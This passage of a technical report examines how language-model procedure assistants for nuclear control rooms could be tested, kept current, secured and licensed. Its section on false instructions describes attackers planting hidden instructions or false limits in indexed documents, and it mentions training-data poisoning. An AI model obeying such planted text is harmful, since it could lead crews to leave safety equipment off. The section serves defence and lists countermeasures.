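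Testers measure the plant's condition and the crew's actions, understanding of the situation and workload. Before the trial, the licensee must identify which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. It must also justify each limit, which can come from an engineering requirement, such as the time available to start a pump, or from performance with an existing system that regulators already accept. The NRC also allows comparison with several earlier systems, or expert judgement. If the crew's performance fails a pass-or-fail measure, the licensee must resolve the problem before the design can be accepted.

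The NRC wrote these criteria for systems that show the same thing to every crew. An assistant may word its answers differently for two crews in the same scenario. Testers would need to record every answer to tell whether one crew did better because of its own work or because it got better advice.

### A trial with planted errors

The following trial is one way to apply these criteria. Its numbers are invented.

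Twelve licensed crews use the assistant in ordinary simulator training for six months. This lets their performance settle, as the NRC asks, and gets them used to an assistant that is nearly always right. Each crew then works through eight one-hour scenarios of similar difficulty. They use the plant's usual procedures in two scenarios, a conventional computerised procedure in two, and the assistant in four. The crews know that something may go wrong with any of the equipment, but not what or when.

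| Session with the assistant | What happens | The crew passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | The reactor trips, many alarms sound, and every answer is correct | completes the required actions in time and follows nearly all of the advice |
| Wrong limit | The level is steady at 24%, and the assistant gives the limit as 20% | starts the standby pump within the time the safety analysis allows |
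| Wrong procedure | The assistant displays approved text for the right pump in the wrong operating state | rejects the procedure before taking any action from it |
| Lost assistant | The assistant fails during a transfer between procedures and later returns with an out-of-date step | finds its place on paper in time and ignores the out-of-date step |

Testers should take the planted errors from mistakes the assistant made in automatic tests, because invented errors might be easier to spot. The test software should insert the wrong answers so that every crew gets the same bad advice. Where possible, the instructors working with a crew shouldn't know which session contains an error, because NUREG-0711 warns that test staff can influence a crew through subtle cues.

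Different crews should run the scenarios in different orders. The NRC prefers planned balancing to random assignment because random assignment controls bias well only with many crews.

Comparing the assistant with the computerised procedure matters as much as testing with planted errors. If crews make just as few mistakes with conventional software, which can't generate a false instruction, the assistant adds a risk without a benefit to justify it.

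This trial would use 96 hours of simulator time and would probably expose a seriously flawed design, but it would not show that crews rarely miss an error. Once a crew has caught one planted error, it will be more suspicious of later answers, so only each crew's first planted error fairly measures how people respond to a surprise. If all 12 crews caught their first error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 5% would take 59 crews without a single miss, far more than one plant has.

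### How many trials are enough

These figures come from a standard calculation. Suppose that an assistant fails with probability q in each trial. The chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5%. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the general bound, ln(1/α)/n, for a confidence level of 1 − α. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

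| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Time at one hour per crew session, run non-stop | Time at 20 seconds per automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 12 days | under 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 4 months | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3.4 years | 1 week |

The nuclear industry already uses statistical testing for some conventional software. Before the Sizewell B plant in England started up, its computerised reactor protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports that the UK regulator recommends statistical testing in its assessment guide for complex safety systems.

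*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) reports a US test of this kind, on software that controls an experimental loop in a research reactor in Idaho. The researchers used the reactor's risk model to select accident sequences, simulated the temperatures, pressures and flows in each, and fed these readings to the control system. They found no software faults in 10,000 tests. By the formula above, this result rules out failure rates higher than about 3 in 10,000.

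Testing cannot feasibly support much stricter claims. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

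An assistant is easier to test than flight software because it receives inputs far less often. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, so it needs an extremely low failure rate per input. A crew might ask an assistant only a few hundred questions a year, and a computer can put those questions to it much faster. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very high reliability for a slow system like this, but they warn that somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. If an expert took five minutes per answer, marking 30,000 answers would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

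Licensees could run fewer crew sessions by testing the assistant and the crew separately. Suppose 3,000 automatic trials without an error showed that the assistant's error rate was below 1 in 1,000, and 59 crews caught every planted error, which puts their miss rate below 1 in 20. Multiplying the two bounds gives fewer than 1 wrong instruction followed in every 20,000, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Showing this directly would take about 60,000 crew sessions at 95% confidence.

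But the multiplication is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the ones the assistant will make in use. After 3,000 trials without an error, nobody knows what the assistant's errors will look like.

### When the formula doesn't apply

The 3/n rule depends on assumptions that are reasonable for a reactor trip system. Bishop and Povyakalo take five of them from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The last column of the table applies them to a procedure assistant.

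| Assumption | Reactor trip system | Procedure assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The tests match real use | Engineers can work out which events will trigger it and how often | Nobody has a record of what crews would ask during accidents |
| Each trial is independent | The software restarts from the same state after a trip | Earlier conversation can affect later answers |
| Testers detect every failure | It should trip in every test | Markers may disagree, or overlook a missing caution |
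| There are more than 100 trials | Easy to meet | Easy to meet with automatic tests, difficult with crews |
| No trial fails | Engineers correct any fault and start again | Long clean runs are unlikely while models write the answers freely |

Matching tests to real use requires an operational profile, a description of the inputs a system will receive and how often each will occur. Testers generate random cases from this profile (EDF Energy, 2024). For an assistant, the profile would have to include operators' questions as well as plant conditions. Developers could collect questions in simulators, but operators may change how they ask once they learn what the assistant handles well. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Passing tests at one plant would therefore not show that the assistant is reliable at a plant with different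 procedures.

A large number of tests can also provide much less evidence than it appears to. Testers could produce 30,000 tests by writing 300 versions of each of 100 scenarios. If the assistant's errors depend mainly on the scenario, these tests are closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% instead of 0.01%.

It would be better to treat a whole procedure as one trial than to reset the assistant before every question. Resetting would help keep the trials independent, but it would also hide faults that build up during a conversation, such as the Korean agent losing track of procedure constraints. If each trial covered a 30-step procedure, 30,000 trials would produce 900,000 answers to mark.

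There would be too many trials to mark by hand, so developers would probably use a second language model. If the marker overlooked 10% of failures at random, testers would need only about 11% more trials to compensate. But if it never noticed missing cautions, no number of trials would reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review of their earlier work, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made a similar point about conventional software. Cheap computing has made very long test runs practical, so the remaining doubts are more about whether the test equipment and the marking can be trusted.

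Even a simple test result can be difficult to judge. In the Idaho reactor test, Chu and colleagues saw one apparent failure that they couldn't reproduce, and traced it to the test equipment. This conclusion was reasonable for software that always responds to the same input in the same way. With an assistant that varies its answers, a failure that doesn't happen again may still be real, and testers would have to count it unless they could prove another cause.

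If a trial fails, the developer will want to correct the fault and continue. Progress then tends to slow, because testing finds the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the example of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

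Corrections can also introduce new faults. Developers usually fix an assistant by changing its instructions or retraining it, and either could alter answers that were right before, so the count of clean trials would have to restart from zero.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the assistant runs on live plant data but the crew can't see its answers. Engineers later compare its answers with what the crew did. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of a language-model assistant in a control room.

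The NRC's NUREG-0711 discusses a related approach, in which a plant installs new displays before they are working and leaves the old ones in place beside them. Operators can get used to the new displays, but the displays add clutter, and someone might try to use one by mistake. A silent trial avoids these problems because the crew never sees the assistant, but for the same reason it doesn't help them learn to use it.

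The main benefit of a silent trial is realistic data. Sensors drift, readings stop updating, and procedures change in the middle of a job. The trial would show whether the assistant interprets the plant's condition correctly in these situations, which simulators may reproduce poorly. It would also give engineers a record of which procedures crews use together.

A silent trial would provide little evidence about how the assistant would perform in an accident. Suppose each of the 94 US reactors ran one for a year, each tripped once, and the assistant made no mistakes after any of the trips. The upper bound on its failure rate after a trip would still be about 3%, and most of those trips would be routine.

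Operators also couldn't question an assistant they can't see, so software would have to ask it a scripted question at each step. When the assistant's answer differed from the crew's action, someone would have to work out which was right, since crews also make mistakes.

### Experience from document search

Suppliers may argue that years of successful document search show their assistants are ready for the control room. Some of this experience is relevant because it can show whether the index picks up new revisions promptly, how often the service is unavailable, and whether retrieval works with a plant's own abbreviations.

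A record of use without serious errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, after a period without failures, an observer with no other information should expect an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. So a year without a serious error would justify only 50% confidence that the next year would also be free of them, even if users had noticed every error and asked the same kinds of question as a crew.

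A supplier's good record with other products adds only limited evidence that a new assistant will be reliable. If all three of its previous assistants met their reliability targets, the corresponding calculation gives an 80% chance that the next one will. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar a search tool is to a control-room guide.

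Combining several kinds of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was usually modest. Even together, a clean test record and a supplier's good history don't prove that the failure rate is very low.

### Testing every possible output

If an assistant displays procedure steps exactly as written, testers can check that part of the system completely. Suppose a plant has 300 procedures averaging 40 steps each, or 12,000 steps in total. In one night, a program could display every step the assistant can show and compare it with the approved file, character by character.

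Engineers could also test some other functions in full. Pairing 300 procedures with six operating states, from full power to refuelling, gives 1,800 combinations. Software could try them all to check that the assistant never offers a procedure in a state for which that procedure isn't approved. The 96 combinations of plant conditions in the power-loss procedure are also few enough to test in full, as long as conventional code chooses the branches.

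Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that software has no faults from evidence that it rarely fails. Testing a small, unchanging function completely can provide evidence that it has no faults, without requiring a prediction of how often crews will use each step. They also recommend choosing designs that make good evidence easier to collect. This is a strong reason for a procedure assistant to display the exact text of procedures rather than give free-form answers.

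The language model's choice of procedure would still need statistical testing, because operators can phrase a request in countless ways. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to combine tests of separate components without assuming that the components fail independently. If a fault in any stage is enough to spoil the instruction, the upper bound on the whole chain's failure rate depends on the stage with the fewest tests without a failure. A licensee that tested its sensor link 30,000 times and the choice of procedure 300 times, all without a failure, could claim only that the chain's failure rate is below 1%.

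After testing the display completely, testers should spend most of their effort on how the model chooses a procedure. They should include cases where two procedures are both valid in the plant's current state, because checking the entry conditions wouldn't catch a wrong choice between them.

### Inspecting the model itself

Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, they try to identify which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. If this worked well enough, engineers could find a fault before any test question triggered it.

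The main nuclear example is Lee's study of a small language model, with about one billion parameters, fine-tuned on boiling-water reactors. Switching off six neurons slightly lowered the model's average score. GPT-4o generated the 1,304 questions and answers from documents on these reactors, and Lee kept a fifth for evaluation. Lee looked for neurons changed by fine-tuning only in the last of the model's main processing layers, so the study could have missed important changes elsewhere.

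Lee also suggests a role for each neuron. Lee labels one "procedural logic" because, with that neuron switched off, the model gave a nonsensical answer about moving from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines. But switching it off did not significantly change the average score, so the label relies on a reading of individual answers. Switching off another of the six slightly improved the score. Lee doesn't report the effect of switching off six randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how special these six are.

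Lee proposes recording the normal activity of a model's important neurons when a regulator approves it, then watching for deviations in use. This monitor would also need testing, because it would be useful only if it gave a warning before most wrong answers and no warning before most right ones. The study didn't measure how often either happens.

Developers could test interpretability methods by planting a fault in a copy of the model. They might train the copy to give the limit in step 7 as 20%, then ask a separate team to find the fault by inspecting the model without asking it about the step. If the team could reliably find many kinds of fault this way, interpretability would deserve some weight in a safety argument. For now, it could help testers decide which topics to examine more closely, but it can't reduce the number of trials they need.

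## Keeping it safe through updates, procedure changes and cyber attack

Tests show how one version of an assistant behaved with one set of documents at one plant. The assistant, the documents and the plant can all change after approval, and the assistant may still answer just as fluently. No US plant has announced an assistant that guides its crews, so there is no service record. The evidence below comes mainly from US security rules and regulators' papers, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

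### What can change

Configuration control means knowing which version of everything is in service and approving each change before it takes effect. Plants already do this for equipment, setpoints and procedures. An assistant has extra parts to track, and its supplier may control some of them.

| What changes | What could go wrong unnoticed | What the licensee should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numerical settings from training) | The supplier puts a new model behind the same product name. It is better on average but confuses two similar pumps | Freeze the model file and repeat the acceptance tests before replacing it |
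| Prompts and settings | A line added to shorten answers also removes cautions | Record every version and repeat the automatic tests |
| Document index | A rebuild separates a caution from its step | Record every build and compare each step with the issued text |
| Procedure revisions | The assistant displays last month's limit | Block the old revision before the new one takes effect |
| Plant modifications | A new level sensor uses a different scale, so the assistant reads 24% as 34% | Add the assistant to the checklist for modifications and test each affected signal |
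| Supplier's hosting | New hardware or software changes some of the answers | Require advance notice in the contract and rerun a fixed set of questions |

A licensee can check that a model file hasn't changed by computing its digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The licensee can't do this if the model runs on a supplier's servers and only the supplier can inspect it.

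Changes can also interact. In the licensing exam tests, fine-tuning the model reversed which way of splitting the handbooks worked best, so a licensee that replaces its model should also retest its index. An assistant that displays exact text needs less retesting, because a new model can change which step appears but not its wording. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC see a similar benefit in building AI systems from separate modules, because a fault is easier to trace to one module and contain there.

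Performance can decline even if the software, including its language model, doesn't change. The three regulators call it data drift when the original data no longer represent what the system receives in use. For example, crews might adopt a new nickname for a pump or start typing in shorthand that the test questions never included. Retraining can correct this, but the regulators warn that it can also introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its training examples.

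### When a revised limit reaches the paper first

Suppose engineers find that the steam generator level gauges are less accurate than they assumed, and raise the limit in step 7 from 30% to 35%. The plant issues revision 12 on Monday morning, and staff replace the paper copies. The assistant's index updates on Sunday nights, so when the reactor trips early on Wednesday and the level settles at 32%, the assistant still has the 30% limit.

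The paper procedure now requires the crew to start the standby pump, but the assistant still displays revision 11, with its limit of 30%. The check passes because the displayed text matches that revision word for word, and the pump stays off.

Most of the safeguards would miss this error, because the citation is genuine, the fetched passage supports the answer, the entry conditions match the plant's state, and the crew repeats "30 per cent" back correctly. An operator who read the paper copy would catch it.

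Conventional software could catch it too, by comparing the revision number of each step with the plant's register of current revisions before displaying anything. On Wednesday the register would list revision 12 and the index would contain revision 11, so the screen should direct the crew to the paper copy. It should do the same if the software can't reach the register.

The plant could also avoid the mismatch by making the change in a fixed order:

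1. Block revision 11 in the assistant.
2. Issue revision 12 on paper.
3. Add the new text to the index and compare it with the issued file, character by character.
4. Ask the assistant some questions whose answers the revision has changed.
5. Remove the block.

For a few hours, the assistant would give no answer about this procedure, which is much safer than giving the old one.

The old limit may survive elsewhere, for example in an alarm procedure, a training handout or a saved answer. A text search would find most of these copies. If the developer fine-tuned the model on earlier procedures, it may also have learned the old 30% figure, and testers could check for that only by asking it questions. An index can also update too early. If the new limit applies only after technicians install new gauges, the index will be wrong until they finish.

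If the assistant's index is updated weekly, a revised procedure takes 3.5 days on average to reach it. A plant that issues 200 revisions a year would therefore have about two outdated procedures in the index at any time (200 × 3.5 / 365). Daily updates would cut the average to about 0.3, but catching the rest requires checking that each procedure is current when the assistant displays it.

### Monitoring the assistant in service

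A useful log would record the question, the plant readings, the passages the system fetched, the answer and what the crew did next. It also needs the versions of the model, prompt, index and procedure in use at the time. Without them, investigators might ask the assistant the same question a month later, get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that the operator had misread the screen.

Reviewing a sample of answers is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose a plant's six crews each ask for 200 instructions a year, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. A reviewer who checked every tenth answer would find a wrong one about once in eight years. Checking all 1,200 at five minutes each would take 100 hours a year, which a plant could manage. Sampling makes more sense for document search, where staff may ask many thousands of questions and mistakes usually take longer to affect the plant.

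Plants should enter an assistant's wrong answers in the corrective action programme, their system for tracking problems, even if the crew caught them. Reports of caught errors, together with the errors that only reviewers found, would give the first real measurement of how often crews catch bad advice. Without this rule, a supervisor might see no reason to report a wrong limit that somebody noticed in time. Some plants now use AI tools to process corrective action reports. A person should judge the importance of any report about an assistant, particularly if the tool runs on the same model as the assistant.

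The licensee also needs to decide in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant. Some events should be enough on their own, such as a crew following a wrong instruction, an outdated procedure appearing on the screen, or a model file's fingerprint changing without explanation.

A limit on the number of errors is harder to set. At one error in 1,000, the plant in this example would expect 1.2 errors a year. If it withdrew the assistant after four errors in a year, random variation alone would trigger the limit in about 3% of years. But if the true error rate tripled, the plant would have only about a 49% chance of reaching four errors within the year. Plants that use the same version could detect such an increase much sooner by pooling their reports.

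### One model at many plants

Safety engineers rely on separate machines seldom failing in the same way at the same time. A common-cause failure violates that assumption, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that one could happen with an AI system installed at several reactor sites.

The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US and Canada tripped nine US reactors within minutes. If their crews had all consulted one model with a gap in its knowledge about losing outside power, several could have received the same wrong advice. A hosted service could also have failed for all nine at once. The industry already has an assistant intended for the whole North American fleet, although it searches documents rather than guiding crews. Some developers want to centralise other functions too. NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) reports that TerraPower hopes to eventually monitor nine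 reactor units from one location.

Using a second model from another developer would help less than it might seem, because both models could make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one question in a million. If a tenth of the errors had a shared cause, such as the same outdated index, both would be wrong on about one in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Models from different companies may also have learned the same mistake from the same public text.

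A paper backup of the procedures needs no model, network or power supply, so few of the faults that could disable or corrupt an assistant would affect it. But it contains the same approved text, so a procedure writer's mistake would appear in both. It also helps only if somebody reads it.

Staggering updates is cheaper than maintaining two models. One plant could use a new version for a month before others adopted it, which would confine many faults to one site. A shared model also has an advantage, because an error that one crew reports can lead to a correction at every plant.

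### The US cyber security rule

Section 73.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "high assurance" that cyber attacks will not compromise plant systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness functions, or support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. Every power reactor licensee must have an NRC-approved plan for meeting this requirement, according to the agency's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2026).

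The rule covers more than safety-related equipment, so a low safety class would not exempt an assistant. It would probably cover an assistant that guided crews through emergency procedures, because false answers could harm an emergency function even if the software had no connection to the controls. It might not cover a document search tool on an office network.

Licensees must protect the integrity and confidentiality of data and software in the systems the rule covers, and keep those systems available. They must also evaluate changes to protected equipment before making them, which they could not do if a supplier updated its model without notice. The evaluation concerns cyber security, so a change could pass it and still make the assistant's answers less accurate. Licensees must keep the records that show compliance for as long as they hold the licence, and keep superseded parts of those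 records for at least three years after replacing them.

NRC's guide *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* describes one accepted way to meet the rule. A June proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would cut about 19% of the guide's security controls and concentrate on those that matter most to safety and security. New applicants could instead choose section 73.110, written for advanced reactors, which scales protection to the consequences of an attack. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to that section, describes its standard as "reasonable assurance". Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 11 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the final rule.

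According to the proposal, no licensee has ever used the NRC's separate process for reporting cyber events. Licensees have reported through the general safety and security channels instead, so the lack of reports in the separate process doesn't show that there have been no attacks. The NRC proposes to abolish that process. It is also moving cyber inspections of operating plants from every two years to every three, according to the NRC staff slides *Cybersecurity Enhancements*. An assistant could go through several versions between inspections.

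### One-way links and where the model runs

Section 73.54 requires several layers of defence and leaves the methods to each plant's plan. It doesn't mention one-way data links, but US plants commonly use one-way hardware to separate control and safety systems from office networks. This hardware stops an assistant from sending commands to the plant but does not protect the assistant itself.

An assistant on the office side of the link can receive plant readings, but an intruder on the office network might alter its index or answers. An assistant on the plant side is harder to attack, but the one-way link can't carry new procedures and security patches to it. Staff would usually check these files and carry them in on portable media, which could lengthen the delay in the step 7 example.

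In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, and there were no human defenders. The simulation resembled an office network more than a reactor's control system, but a plant's document assistant is likely to run on the office network.

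A licensee can run some models on its own computers, including the one that took the licensing exam. This keeps questions and documents on site and lets the licensee freeze the model's version. But the licensee loses access to the strongest models, which their developers usually offer only as hosted services, and its own staff have to maintain the system. Cloud hosting shifts that work to a supplier, but the plant is then exposed to the supplier's weaknesses as well as its own. NRC staff are still researching how plants could use cloud services safely for critical systems.

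Licensees are not allowed to send some plant data to a hosted assistant. They may currently store safeguards information, such as sensitive details of a plant's security, only on standalone computers. The NRC's June proposal would allow staff to view it from networked computers under strict controls. A program that automatically collects documents for an index would need to exclude safeguards information.

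Under the US Department of Energy's export controls (Part 810), sharing non-public reactor technology with a foreign company or foreign national can count as an export, even inside the US. Many countries have general authorisation to receive it, and others need specific approval. A licensee would therefore have to know where its supplier's servers are and who can read the prompts and logs, since either could contain pages from plant documents.

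### False instructions in documents

An attacker may be able to manipulate the assistant without breaking into it, by getting a document into its index. A language model can't reliably distinguish information from instructions in the passages it receives, so the document could include an instruction to ignore a limit or recommend a particular action. This instruction could be in a part of the file that human readers don't see. The document could also contain a false limit.

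The risk depends on who can add documents. Controlled procedures go through review and approval, but an index of past events or suppliers' reports has many contributors. If an assistant searches both, a poorly checked report could affect its answer about a procedure.

Attackers can also target the data used to train a model. AISI said its October 2025 research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that many AI systems contain data and software from outside sources, which a licensee may have no practical way to inspect.

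Several defences follow from the way an assistant works:

- Admit procedures to the index only from the document control system, and verify their fingerprints.
- Remove hidden text and keep outside reports in a separate index.
- Have conventional software copy procedure steps, so that a planted sentence can't change their wording.
- Give the model no ability to send messages, change files or operate equipment.
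- Plant harmless false instructions in a test copy of the index and see whether the assistant follows them.

Instructing the model to ignore commands in documents may help, but the model can fail to follow that instruction. A second model that screens documents for attacks may also help, but it can fail as well. Exact display gives stronger protection. A planted sentence could still influence which procedure the model selects, so the checks on entry conditions and revision numbers remain necessary.

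### Freezing a model or replacing it

If a licensee freezes its model, its existing test results remain useful, but the model's errors remain too. Replacing the model may reduce the number of errors but will introduce some new ones. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe the pace of AI development as "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical approach to change.

Newer models often make fewer mistakes, but not at every task. On the business-procedure benchmark described earlier, one newer Claude model scored lower than an older one. A supplier's general claim of improvement therefore cannot replace a test on the plant's own procedures.

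An update that reduces a model's errors can still increase risk for a while. Suppose the old model gives 100 wrong answers in 10,000 and the new one gives 60, of which 40 are old errors and 20 are new. After two years with the old model, the plant knows its errors well, and software blocks and crew training stop 95% of them. Crews have never seen the new errors and catch half. The new model therefore lets through 12 wrong answers in 10,000, compared with 5 for the old one.

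| Model | Old errors that get through | New errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 of 100 | None | 5 |
| New | 2 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 12 |

Although the new model is more accurate, crews would follow more than twice as many wrong instructions until plant staff learned its weaknesses. If the model made fewer new errors, or crews caught a larger share of errors, it would be safer from the first day. The licensee therefore needs to compare individual errors as well as totals.

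Freezing the model permanently isn't a good answer either. The supplier may stop supporting it, attackers may find weaknesses in it, and a much better replacement could eventually prevent enough errors to justify switching. Even while the model's weights stay fixed, the software that runs it needs security patches.

A reasonable compromise would be to update the documents continuously but keep the model's weights fixed between refuelling outages, which US plants usually have every 18 to 24 months. Engineers could test a candidate model on the questions in the plant's log. These would be a better sample of what crews ask than anything available before the first approval, although they would include few questions from accidents. Experts could then examine every question that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong, and instructors could use those errors in simulator training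 before the plant switches models.

Each replacement would still require new trials with crews, so a plant might sensibly skip a small improvement. If a serious fault appears between outages, the licensee should withdraw the affected function and have crews use the approved procedures without it. A hurried replacement might correct that fault but introduce others that nobody has tested for.

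## How permission is obtained in different countries

Nuclear regulators usually approve a particular use at a particular plant, or accept the licensee's own case for it. A supplier can't obtain a general certificate that its assistant is safe for nuclear control rooms. The NRC states that it looks at how licensees use AI in activities it already regulates, and does not regulate AI as a standalone technology. The same software could therefore need a formal licence change to guide operators through an accident but no permission to search old reports.

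No regulator appears to have ruled on a language-model assistant that guides a crew. The evidence below comes from laws, industry guidance, regulators' slides and mock reviews of other kinds of AI, so any statement about how a rule would treat an assistant is an inference.

The comparison uses the same assistant for every country. It receives plant readings through a one-way link, displays approved procedure steps word for word, and answers operators' questions in its own words. The existing panels and paper procedures stay in place.

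### The US test for changes without approval

Section 50.59 of the federal regulations lets a licensee change its plant or procedures without asking the NRC first, provided the change passes a test. The test compares the change with the plant's updated safety analysis report, which describes the design and shows how the plant would withstand accidents. It has three stages:

1. If the change requires new technical specifications, the licensee needs a licence amendment.
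2. Engineers screen the change by asking whether it could harm a function described in the report. If it couldn't, they record their reasons and go ahead.
3. If it could, they answer eight questions. A "yes" to any of them means that the licensee needs an amendment.

The first four questions are whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. The next two are whether it could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The seventh concerns limits that protect the barriers against a radioactive release, and the eighth concerns the calculation methods in the report.

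*Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2020) explains how to apply the test to software. The NRC has endorsed this guidance, according to the institute's *10 CFR 50.59 Digital I&C Screening and Evaluation Training*. The guidance covers computer programs and displays, including those that are not safety-related, so it would apply to an assistant. It does not automatically count added software as harmful.

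NEI has engineers consider four operator tasks for anything that people use. The middle columns of this table summarise two of NEI's worked examples, and the last column applies the same method to the assistant in step 7.

| Operator task | A touch screen replaces a valve knob | Customisable screens replace fixed panels | The assistant guides step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing changes | Not involved | Harder, because operators can leave readings off the screen | Affected if operators read the level from the assistant |
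| Assessing the situation | Not involved | Harder, because the layout can vary | Affected, because the assistant reports whether the check passes |
| Planning a response | Not involved | Harder for the same reason | Affected, because the assistant selects the step |
| Carrying it out | Involved, with no harm | Slower, but still in time | Unchanged, because the operator uses the same switch |

The touch screen passes the screening, but the customisable screens don't, because the safety analysis report states that certain readings will always be available to operators. The plant's safety analysis also assumes a response time, and the screens take longer to use, but this does not count against them because the engineers found that operators could still act soon enough. An assistant that took 20 seconds to answer might pass for the same reason.

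A licensee could argue that the assistant also passes, because it removes nothing from the control room and operators can still read every instrument and follow the paper procedure. But NEI's examples of harmful effects include a greater chance of operating equipment wrongly and "creation of new potential failure modes". Both would apply if the assistant gave a wrong limit that led a crew to leave a pump off.

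The answer probably depends on what the safety analysis assumes. If it relies on operators starting the standby pump within ten minutes, an assistant that might persuade them not to start it could harm a function described in the report, and engineers should go on to the eight questions. An assistant that only searches records of past events would normally need only the screening.

### How an assistant would fare on the eight questions

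For digital equipment, four of the eight answers depend largely on whether engineers judge the likelihood of a software common-cause failure to be "sufficiently low". NEI defines this as much lower than the likelihood of the single failures considered in the safety analysis, and comparable to that of design flaws and maintenance errors that the analysis leaves out.

They consider the design, the quality of the development process and the operating experience. A strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. In NEI's example, thorough testing can compensate for a lack of operating experience if an analysis also accounts for the untested states. Engineers could use this approach for the software that displays procedure steps, which they can test completely, but not for the model's free-form answers.

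NEI tells engineers to assess people, as well as software failures, as possible causes of accidents and malfunctions. A wrong answer from the assistant that led an operator to trip the reactor would count, even if the software had run as its developers intended.

The licensee makes all these judgements itself. If it decides it doesn't need an amendment, section 50.59 requires it to document why, according to NRC staff. It must also send the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every two years, and inspectors check a sample. A change that went no further than screening might not appear in that summary. An assistant could therefore guide a US crew for some time before anyone at the NRC examined the licensee's reasoning.

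Plants may also use AI to help decide whether a change needs NRC approval under section 50.59. At an NRC workshop in September 2025, the assistant supplier Nuclearn gave a talk on how AI is transforming this work, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. A plant that used such a tool to help decide whether an assistant needed approval would want a person to do that review from scratch.

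The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let licensees use risk calculations to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunction likelihood is no more than minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that these calculations could use measures such as core damage frequency, together with safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The calculations would supplement the existing analysis.

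This could make some decisions more consistent, but for an assistant the result would depend on how many of its wrong answers crews miss, and nobody has measured that. A licensee that assumed crews miss few of them could find the increase very small and proceed without approval. The NRC should at least require evidence from crew trials before it accepts that assumption.

### Licence amendments and topical reports

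If the assistant fails the test, the licensee applies for an amendment, describing the change and explaining why the plant would remain safe. NRC staff send questions, may visit the plant, and can attach conditions to the approval. Members of the public who would be affected can ask for a hearing.

According to K&L Gates, new hearing rules apply to contested cases that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026. Most licence amendments fall into the middle of three tracks, usually with a 12-month schedule. Language models develop faster than that, so an approval tied to one model could be out of date by the time it was granted. A licensee would do better to ask for approval of the fixed parts, such as the display software and revision checks, along with the tests that any replacement model must pass. The NRC would then have to decide how much the licensee could change within those limits.

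Approval of a topical report is the closest US equivalent to product approval. A supplier or industry group submits a report on one technical subject, NRC staff review it once, and licensees can then refer to it in their applications. The approval comes with conditions, and each licensee must show that its plant meets them.

The NRC used this route for software related to today's AI tools. In 2000, it accepted an EPRI topical report on software that estimates what an instrument should read from the readings of other instruments, so that technicians could calibrate less often. The approval covered the general concept and left 14 requirements for individual plants to address when they applied to change their calibration intervals.

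An assistant's supplier could submit a topical report asking the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review how its software fetches, checks and displays a step. That report couldn't establish whether the software's index matches a particular plant's procedures or whether the plant's crews notice wrong answers. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), an NRC presentation, recommends talking to the agency before applying and sharing draft topical reports, which has helped in current AI projects.

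### Gaps in the existing rules

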